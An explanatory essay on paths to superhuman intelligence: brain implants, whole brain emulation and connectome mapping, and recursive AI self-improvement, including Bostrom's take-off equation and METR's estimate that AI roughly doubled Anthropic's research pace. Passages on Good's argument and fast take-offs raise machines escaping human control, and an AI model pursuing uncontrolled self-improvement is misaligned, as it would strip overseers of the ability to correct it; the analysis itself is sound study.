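According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thinks that "downloading" knowledge from one brain to another is probably infeasible because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Computers can exchange files because they store data in a shared format, which brains lack. People already get around this by putting their thoughts into words, and a brain link that carried only words would do the same job as a telephone.

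Speech implants have a mild version of the problem because they depend on data collected separately from each patient, which Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* calls a major barrier to wider use. But brains may have more in common than this suggests. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink adapted one participant's decoder to another participant by changing 1% of its internal settings, and that it worked better than the second participant's existing decoder.

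That experiment involved moving a cursor, and the brain areas that control movement have a broadly similar layout in everyone, so it is weak evidence about concepts such as "justice" or "prime number", which people learn at different times and connect to different memories. Still, it shows that a shared format isn't strictly necessary if software can learn to translate.

### Joining people with AI

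Musk wants implants to do more than restore lost abilities. According to Erler and Müller (2025) in *AI as IA*, he reasons that continued progress in AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. Erler and Müller find it much less clear how the merger would work.

A small step in that direction came in November 2026. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes a prototype, tested with one participant, that lets him use his implant to instruct the AI agent Grok to carry out tasks on a computer. This is valuable to someone who can't type, but a healthy person can give Grok the same instructions with a keyboard. Erler and Müller distinguish tools from true enhancements with the example of a calculator, which gives the right answer without improving the user's mathematical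 ability. By that standard, Grok remains a tool even when the instructions come from an implant.

Musk has predicted that implants will beat the record for data rates by orders of magnitude. Neuralink's latest cursor record was only about 9% above the previous record of 10.39 bits per second. *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) also discusses this. Although Ashlee Vance has visited the company dozens of times since 2018, he declines in *The Merge* to say how fast the technology will progress.

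Other companies have similar ambitions. Paradromics (2026) says it wants to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and reports stable recordings from two sheep for more than four years. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. In *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at a company named Uploading, sketch a future with five levels, from commands and language to two-way "cognitive exchange".

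Supporters can reply to the objection about formats that the brain might learn to use a new channel by itself. Neuralink's users start by trying to move a hand, but within minutes they stop thinking about the hand and just move the cursor. Cochlear implants provide better evidence, because they send information into the brain. About 20 electrodes in the inner ear give the brain a very crude version of sound, and many deaf adults learn to understand speech with them over several months.

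These examples show that the brain can adapt to a poor substitute for a channel it already had. To use a link to a database or an AI system, the brain would have to learn something with no natural counterpart. Even if it succeeded, the person would still have to make sense of the incoming information.

### Linking brains and adding tissue

Benson-Tilsen shares much of Bostrom's skepticism about connecting brains to computers. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that programmers don't know how a computer should process neural signals to make them more useful for thinking. He is more interested in connecting neurons to other neurons, which may already be able to organize themselves.

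One kind of brain-computer interface would connect distant parts of a single brain. Long-range nerve fibers and their insulation take up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between regions matters for intelligence. Wires could carry more signals, faster and in less space. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record, so adding more would do serious damage.

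Linking two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections, close to the number implants can provide now. Two linked people could exchange information faster than by talking, and perhaps share half-formed ideas that neither could put into words. But Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether they would solve philosophical problems much better than two people in conversation. The link would also depend entirely on each brain learning to interpret the other's signals.

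Surgeons could also add neurons, either by transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown cells into a brain or by connecting the brain to living tissue in a vat. A hundred million neurons is only about 0.1% of the 86 billion in a human brain, so a transplant of that size might do little unless the new cells were unusually well placed. Researchers can't yet grow high-quality neurons in the lab, and the extra cells would not help if long-range communication is the bottleneck.

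Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares implants with added tissue in a simple mathematical model. However powerful the attached computer is, the flow of information between it and the person cannot exceed the brain's own processing capacity:

flow ≤ capacity of the brain

Added tissue would raise the right-hand side because it would become part of the brain. Kitamura assumes that the tissue would also threaten the person's sense of identity more as it grew, and therefore favors combining a smaller amount of tissue with an implant. The model contains no experimental data and assumes that more tissue means more capacity, which researchers would have to demonstrate.

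### Testing for better reasoning

To show a gain in general reasoning, researchers could give people with implants many kinds of unfamiliar problems, turning the device on in some sessions and off in others, in random order. Scores would have to rise across the whole set by more than practice could explain. If the implant connected to an AI system, a comparison group would need to use the same system on an ordinary screen, because otherwise the experiment would only measure how good the AI was. Paralyzed participants should have no time limit, since an implant that helped them answer faster would raise their scores on a timed test even if they reasoned no better.

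The speech and cursor trials have other aims. Neuralink's speech study, for instance, mainly counts adverse events in the first 12 months, with speech performance as a secondary measure. Some researchers have tested whether brain stimulation improves memory. In 2018 a team from Wake Forest and the University of Southern California stimulated the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. The team used patterns based on the patients' own neural activity during correct answers, and their short-term memory scores improved by about 37%. The effect is large, but it involves only one mental faculty and was found in people whose illness often impairs that faculty.

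Researchers have tested whether stimulating the brain from outside the skull improves reasoning. In 2013 Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of healthy volunteers as the volunteers solved visual puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests. The volunteers solved the harder puzzles faster but did not get more of them right.

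## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, would replace the biological brain with a working copy in software, whereas an implant leaves that brain in place, with its slow neurons and limited lifespan.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it had none.

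### Three steps and a trade-off

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom divides the work into three steps:

1. **Scanning.** Machines cut a preserved brain into thin slices and feed them through an array of microscopes.
2. **Reconstruction.** Software turns the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves.
3. **Simulation.** A powerful computer runs the whole structure.

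Whole brain emulation requires more neuroscience when the scan is poorer or the computer is weaker. Researchers have to understand the brain to fill in what a poor scan misses, much as a clerk copying a smudged page in a foreign language has to know the language to fill in the missing letters. A weak computer forces them to leave details out, so they have to know which details don't matter. Bostrom thinks brute force might succeed with only slightly more knowledge of the brain than scientists had in 2009, if the scan is good enough and the computer is powerful enough.

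Sandberg and Bostrom explain why emulating a brain might require little understanding of it. An emulator needs a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of how those parts produce intelligence.

### Brain maps so far

Nearly all detailed brain maps come from electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. Researchers image the brain tissue in slices that are often only tens of nanometers thick. Neuroscientists call the finished wiring map a connectome.

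The newest complete map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Google made it with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it for Google in September 2026 in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. It took about a decade, according to Leong (2026) in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*. Leong reports about 125 million synaptic connections, while International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports more than 300 million individual synapses. The table's count for the female fly comes from FlyWire, the project that mapped her brain, and the worm, mouse and human figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

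| Tissue | Share of the brain | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (1986) | Whole nervous system | About 300 | About 5,000 |
| Female fruit fly (2024) | Whole brain | 139,255 | Over 50 million |
| Male fruit fly (2026) | Whole brain and nerve cord | Over 166,000 | 125 million to over 300 million |
| Mouse visual cortex (2025) | 1 mm³, about 0.2% | About 120,000 | 523 million |
| Human temporal cortex (2024) | 1 mm³, about a millionth | About 16,000 cells | 150 million |

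A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, with somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses.

The mammal maps are also much less reliable than the fly maps. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, so people have to check the results. Checking the female fly brain took 33 person-years. By January 2025, people had corrected about 1,700 axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's output, in the mouse sample. The first release of the human sample had only 104 checked cells, and each took an expert more than three and a half hours. At that rate, checking a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years.

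Better software will have to do most of this work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing programs have cut the rate of key errors by at least 90%. A newer method gives each neuron a random combination of 18 marker proteins, which acts as a barcode. If a neuron's trail breaks off, software can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. In a piece of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with this method as with conventional single-color labeling.

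Microscopes are another bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes, each with 91 beams. For a human brain, they cite an estimate of about 30,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. The images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes), about two thousand times as much as images of a mouse brain.

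### The price of a neuron

The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map, in 2025 dollars, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, the neurons of a mouse brain would cost

70,000,000 × $100 = $7 billion

and those of a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost heading toward about $1 by 2030 and sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human. Those budgets allow about $14 for each mouse neuron and $1.16 for each human one.

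The zebrafish cost per neuron is probably too low an estimate for mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes. But if the cost reached $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would be a very large public project, and mapping a mouse brain would cost only about $70 million.

### From a map to a working model

The best-known model built from a complete fly brain map is the work of Philip Shiu and colleagues, who published it in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, describe how it works. It contains more than 127,000 neurons from the female fly. Each one adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings, and the model calculates the strength of each connection from the map:

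strength = ± (number of synapses) × one constant

The sign is plus if the sending neuron excites others and minus if it inhibits them. Shiu's team adjusted only the constant, setting it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then stimulated other taste neurons in the model, as well as the neurons that detect touch on the antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also led the team to discover that one little-known type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

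This is a very good result for a model with one adjustable number, and it supports Bostrom's view that researchers can copy a circuit without a theory of what it does. But the tests covered only feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already knew well. The model's neurons also stay silent until stimulated, unlike a living brain, which is always active.

Flies may also be unusually easy to model this way. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that fly brains are wired very similarly from one animal to the next and that this wiring largely determines what they do. Learning plays a much greater role in the mammalian cortex, so two synapses that look alike could have very different strengths because of what the animal has experienced. A count of synapses would miss this difference.

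### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its video shows a simulated insect walking, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder calling it the first "embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The brain was essentially the 2024 model, and the new part was the link to a virtual body, which Eon had not released when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared.

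That link matters because the female fly's map covers only the brain. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that Eon could not trace the real motor neurons, so it connected the brain's signals to movement patterns in the body model. Much of the lifelike walking may come from those patterns. The article also says the system reproduces behavior with 91% accuracy, but that figure appears to come from the 2024 tests, which covered particular neurons and circuits and used no virtual body. The simulated fly can't form long-term memories because its connections never change.

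Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers used a neural network based on a roundworm's connectome to control a virtual fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes the result as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. If a worm's wiring can move a fly's body, natural-looking movement is weak evidence that a model has captured how a fly's brain works.

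The release of the male fly's map in September 2026 led to many similar demonstrations, in which programmers had the simulated brain play video games such as *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* explains that in *Doom* the programmer chose which neurons would control moving, turning and shooting. The *Beat Saber* fly had learned one song and couldn't play others. Mineault concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". But he thinks the new map could help considerably because it includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, so researchers could use the fly's own wiring for a link that Eon had to improvise.

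Eon's next goal is to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That looks very unlikely, at least for a model based on a real mouse's complete wiring. One of the larger mapping projects under way has five years to image up to 10 mm³, which is 2–3% of a mouse brain.

### Missing chemistry

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. Much of a neuron's behavior depends on which receptors it has and how many it has of each kind of ion channel, the pores that let electric charge through its membrane. Neurons also release substances that spread beyond the synapses and change how whole circuits respond. Scientists have found between 500 and 850 small signaling proteins and protein fragments in the mouse brain, but can track only a few of them in a living animal.

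Work on the roundworm suggests that these omissions matter. Biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists attempts since about 1997 to simulate the worm. A 2024 model covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons and can only zigzag forward. The model doesn't learn, although real worms do.

One team tested the wiring diagram by activating neurons in living worms with light and measuring how others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside the synapses. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports the same mismatch but also describes two preprints in which the wiring still helped to predict activity. A connectome therefore contains information about how a brain works, but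 not enough to emulate one.

Better scans could supply some of the missing chemical information. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells and enlarges it, so that an ordinary light microscope can pick out fine detail. The tissue keeps its proteins, which researchers can label. One group has located more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain, and another has traced dense wiring in a volume much smaller than the 1 mm³ mouse map. Nobody has yet both located proteins this way and traced the wiring across a whole mammal brain.

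Recording a brain's activity before scanning it would also help, because researchers could adjust the model until it matched the recordings. But Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. They recommend studying small animals until scientists have rules for inferring a neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry, then applying those rules to larger brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls this half of the problem "functionalization" and treats it as largely separate from scanning.

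This puts current research on the difficult side of Bostrom's trade-off, because scans leave out so much chemistry that brute force won't be enough and neuroscience has to fill the gaps. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* notes that no existing model has all the components an emulation would need. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

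### Computers at human scale

Simulation has come closer to the scale of a human brain than scanning has. In one project that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a team simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors. Each second of brain activity took between 65 and 119 seconds to compute.

The team had no human connectome to work from, so it estimated the connections from the kind of brain scans hospitals use, which can't show individual neurons. The resulting network is the size of a human brain, but it isn't a copy of any particular person's. It also has fewer synapses than even the low estimate for a real brain. Adding more detail to each neuron would require much more computing power, and nobody knows how much detail is necessary.

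### Many copies of an ordinary mind

An emulation of an ordinary person would have no better ideas than that person, so Bostrom's case for very rapid change depends on running many emulations and running them fast.

Suppose that copying a mind takes one hour, within his estimate of minutes or hours, and that every copy is then copied in turn. The number of copies doubles each hour, and after 20 hours there are

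2²⁰ = 1,048,576

copies of one person. Each has all the original's skills from the start, whereas a child with an improved genome would first have to grow up. Another 20 hours would bring the number past a trillion, which is Bostrom's population threshold for a posthuman society.

An hour is a reasonable guess for how long it would take to copy a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need about the same, a whole human brain would take up roughly 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). Copying that in an hour would mean moving about 560 gigabytes a second, which a large data center could do.

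The harder condition to meet is that enough hardware already exists. If each copy needed as many processors as the human-scale simulation, a million copies would need nearly 15 billion processors, and each copy would think at least 65 times more slowly than a person. Once the spare computers ran out, the population could grow only as fast as factories built more computers or programmers made the emulations more efficient.

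A million copies of a good engineer would be less useful than a million different good engineers, at least at first, because the copies would all know the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. They could specialize, but that would take time.

Running them faster would shorten that time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a mind running 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain would live through a year in

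8,760 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 8.8 hours

Bostrom suggests that emulations might run thousands or even millions of times faster than a biological brain. A fast enough emulation would be what he later called a speed superintelligence. Today's human-scale simulation runs at least 65 times slower than a brain, so computers would have to run it at least 65,000 times faster to reach a thousand times the brain's speed. That is about 16 doublings, not counting the extra computation that more realistic neurons would need.

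Speed would help most with work that a mind can do alone or on a computer, such as mathematics and programming. It would help much less with laboratory work, because experiments would still take just as long. To an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, a week-long experiment would seem to take about 19 years.

Emulation could be radical without improving the quality of thought. If the original person had an IQ of 120, every copy would too, so no number of copies would meet Bostrom's cognitive threshold for a posthuman society, an IQ of about 225. He still thinks uploading would almost certainly make a society posthuman by other criteria, including population size and life expectancy. Uploads would live longer because they would not age and could keep backups.

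### Consciousness and identity

The 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap deliberately avoided the philosophy of mind and identity. Their definitions still distinguish a "mind emulation", which is detailed enough to produce the experiences of a mind, from a "person emulation", which reproduces the mind of a particular person.

People who think an emulation would be conscious usually argue that consciousness depends on how the brain's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so an emulation that preserved those relations would preserve the experience too. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, so a model of a brain need not have experiences. A common reply is that thinking may be more like arithmetic than like rain, because a simulated calculation still gives a real answer. An emulation's behavior couldn't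 settle the question, since both sides could expect it to act exactly like a person and to insist that it was conscious.

The methods Bostrom describes destroy the brain, so a person who chose uploading would have to trust that the emulation was really them. Copying makes this harder to believe, because two copies would have equal claims to be the original, yet two different minds can't both be the same person. Some philosophers conclude that identity matters less than people think, and that it is enough if someone continues to have the person's memories and character.

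Neither problem would stop emulations from speeding up research, because an unconscious copy of a mathematician could still prove theorems. The problems matter more to the question of whether uploading enhances anyone. If the copies were conscious, the welfare of a million new people would also count, and switching off a copy could amount to killing a person.

### Spillover into brain-inspired AI

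In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) expects cruder technology to produce "a distorted human-ish mind" before any faithful emulation. Even before that, he thinks, the research would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing its biology in full.

His reasoning is plausible because an AI developer can use one good idea from the brain and ignore the rest, whereas someone building an emulation has to get every important part right. Sandberg and Bostrom listed such spin-offs among the benefits of emulation research in 2008. By 2014 Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI an undesirable route to superintelligence, because its developers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

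So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI. AI traced the neurons in the male fly's brain and smoothed over the gaps where the tissue had been cut. The fly maps have confirmed some designs that AI developers already used. Mineault, for example, compares the repeating circuits behind the fly's eye to a convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition. AI has advanced so far without detailed brain maps that the spillover from brain mapping to AI looks less important than it did in 2014. It could still happen, because no one has yet mapped a whole mammal brain, and those maps are the most likely to provide new ideas about intelligence.

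## Machine intelligence that improves itself

AI developers can build a thinking machine without copying a brain, and the machines they build can help design the next ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Genetic methods allow a slow version, since a child from a laboratory-bred embryo might grow up to invent a better way of breeding embryos. Each turn of that loop would take 25 years or more, while AI companies finish new models every few months.

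### Good's argument

I. J. Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
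4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The third step follows almost by definition from the first two. The fourth needs more support, because improvements can continue forever without adding up to much. Suppose that the first machine's design adds 10 units of intelligence, the next design adds 5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before:

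10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20

The total never passes 20, but it would have no ceiling if each design added as much as the one before. Good's steps do not show which pattern to expect or how long each new design would take.

The argument also assumes a more capable machine than necessary. An earlier version by Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, requires only a machine that is "good enough" to design a better one. Such a machine could be worse than people at most other things. Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

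### Speed, copying, memory and editing

Bostrom's 2014 book lists advantages that would let machines go far beyond brains. The first is speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary computer chip runs at about 2 billion cycles a second:

2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000

This compares parts, not whole minds. The human-scale brain simulation runs on such chips but is still far slower than a brain, because simulating each neuron takes a great many calculations.

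Any AI system can be copied, as an uploaded mind could be. A company that has trained one AI to be a good researcher can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. An AI's memory is also easier to expand than a person's, because a data center can grow while a brain has to fit inside a skull. A person can keep only about four items in mind at once, but current language models can work with the text of several novels at a time.

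Editability matters most for self-improvement. A developer can change a copy of an AI system, test it, and keep or delete the result, often within days, whereas an edited embryo has to grow up first. But today's models are harder to edit than Bostrom's list might suggest. They consist of billions of numbers set by training, and developers understand only a little about what those numbers do. Developers mostly change a model by training it further and testing the result, so progress depends on running many experiments.

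### Effort and recalcitrance

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with one equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a later post from the online reading group on his book, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. It can come from the developers, from the rest of the world or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to make the system smarter.

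In a made-up example of the equation, a system starts with an intelligence of 1 on an arbitrary scale unrelated to IQ. At a recalcitrance of 1, one unit of effort adds one unit of intelligence a year.

If a human team supplies a steady one unit of effort and recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows linearly by 1 every year, from 1 to 11 over ten years.

Now suppose the system does the work itself, so the effort equals its intelligence. A smarter system improves faster, which makes it smarter still. Its intelligence grows exponentially, reaching 2.7 after one year, 7.4 after two and about 22,000 after ten.

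Finally, suppose that the system still does all the work, but recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence. When the system reaches 50, each further unit takes 50 times as much effort as the first one did, and the system has 50 units of effort to give:

50 ÷ 50 = 1

Growth is back to one unit a year, and intelligence again reaches 11 after ten years. A system could therefore take over all of its own research and still improve no faster than it would with a fixed human team. This case fits PhilGoetz's reading of the history of science, in which output stayed flat while the number of scientists rose sharply.

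Bostrom's own example in the book is more dramatic. He supposes that steady outside effort has been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months. Constant effort can do that only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves. He then adds the system's own effort, starting from what he calls the crossover, the point where the system supplies as much effort as everyone else combined. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after that 4.7 months and the third 2.7 months. Eighteen months after the crossover, the equation gives infinite intelligence.

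Nobody expects that to happen literally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom calls his equations "intended for illustration only". He notes that recalcitrance would have to change as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, and that treating intelligence as a single number oversimplifies it.

### Slow, moderate and fast take-offs

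Bostrom calls the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence a take-off, and sorts them by how long they last. A slow take-off takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The duration limits what people could do in response. Governments could pass laws and see how they worked during a slow take-off, but a fast one could be over before most people had heard of it.

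The shape of the growth curve does not determine which kind of take-off occurs. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so if each doubling takes ten years, growth is exponential but the take-off is slow, lasting a century. Bostrom's 18-month example is a moderate take-off, although its growth is faster than exponential. He considers a moderate or fast take-off likely.

### Whether the easy improvements come first

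Critics of the intelligence explosion argue that developers make the easy improvements first, so recalcitrance rises as they go. Bostrom replies that the outcome depends on whether effort or recalcitrance grows faster. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, the system supplies all the effort, its effort equals its intelligence, and its intelligence starts at 1.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance … | Intelligence after ten years |
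|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | Infinite after one year |
| Stays the same | About 22,000 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 36 |
| Rises in proportion | 11 |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | 4.6 |

The objection is stronger than Bostrom suggests in his reply. Even in the third row, where effort grows faster than recalcitrance, each doubling takes longer than the last, so there is no explosion. If recalcitrance rises in this way at all, growth can stay exponential only if effort grows faster than intelligence. That could happen, because a better system attracts investment, which pays for more computers to run more copies. If doubling a system's intelligence also doubled the number of copies, total effort would quadruple, and growth would remain exponential even if recalcitrance doubled.

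A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* thought that Bostrom's argument had to rest on this kind of growth in effort. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance mainly because spare computing power and a large store of written text might already be available when the right software arrived. The commenter replied that developers had probably used up both, and that each was a one-off gain anyway. The commenter was wrong about the text, since developers later trained large language models on much of the internet, but was right that interest in AI would bring in more effort. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

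Easy improvements are usually called *low-hanging fruit*, and more improvements may become easy as AI systems get better. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes progress as a series of overlapping S-shaped curves, one for each kind of work that helps to build the next AI. Each kind speeds up progress for a while, and then its effect levels off. Later kinds take more intelligence than the early ones, which weak systems can do. On this view, the best sign of an imminent jump in progress is that AI systems have just learned to do a new kind of this work.

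Early in 2026, AI systems were mostly making the easy kinds of improvement. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents try to improve the training of a small model. The agents found real improvements, but these were changes like adjusting the constants in a standard training algorithm. One was a change of random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run. Karpathy found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

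Nobody has good measurements of how recalcitrance changes. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, asked how much a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, would speed up AI progress. They concluded that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would help most.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

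Some of the best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine its internal data and interview its staff for about 11 weeks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In findings published on November 5, 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

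METR relied partly on Anthropic's own index of test scores. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

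These estimates can be put into Bostrom's equation if recalcitrance has stayed constant. Call the old pace 1.0. The new pace is 2.0, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 1.0, so its share of the total effort is

0.8 ÷ 2.0 = 40%

If the true pace were 1.3, AI's share would be about 18%, and if it were 3, about 53%. Anthropic would have passed Bostrom's crossover only if the pace were near the top of METR's range. The calculation is rough because it excludes from AI's share the work AI was already doing before October 2025, and because it adds human and machine effort as if they were separate. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. If the company lost either its researchers or its models, the pace would probably fall by much more than that side's calculated share.

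Individual researchers report far larger gains than the company as a whole has made. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the ratings were accurate, they would not mean that overall progress was 12 times as fast, because some tasks that AI doesn't speed up would still hold up the rest.

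An estimate from early 2026 shows the effect of such waiting. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times but the speed-up in overall AI progress at only about 1.15. Those numbers fit together if engineering takes about a third of the time that progress requires:

1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 1.6) ≈ 1.14

Under that assumption, even instant engineering would make progress only 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires AI to help with other parts of the work too, such as choosing and interpreting experiments. To make such bottlenecks visible, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

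Estimates rose during the year. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

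METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other kinds of work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely more on METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

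METR saw no sign of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that full self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

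A doubled pace of progress is not enough to show a feedback loop. Progress had sped up before, when AI did much less of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores on Epoch's own index to April 2024, around when companies began to train models to reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to the same change. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as others. A single good human idea can also raise the pace of progress. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

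### Google's slower-looking data

Unlike METR's report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published a month earlier on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own AI research and development. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

The underlying numbers, which *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives, are closer to METR's than the two headlines suggest. Google DeepMind combined 92 tests into an index of its models' abilities. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterward:

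0.118 ÷ 0.091 ≈ 1.3

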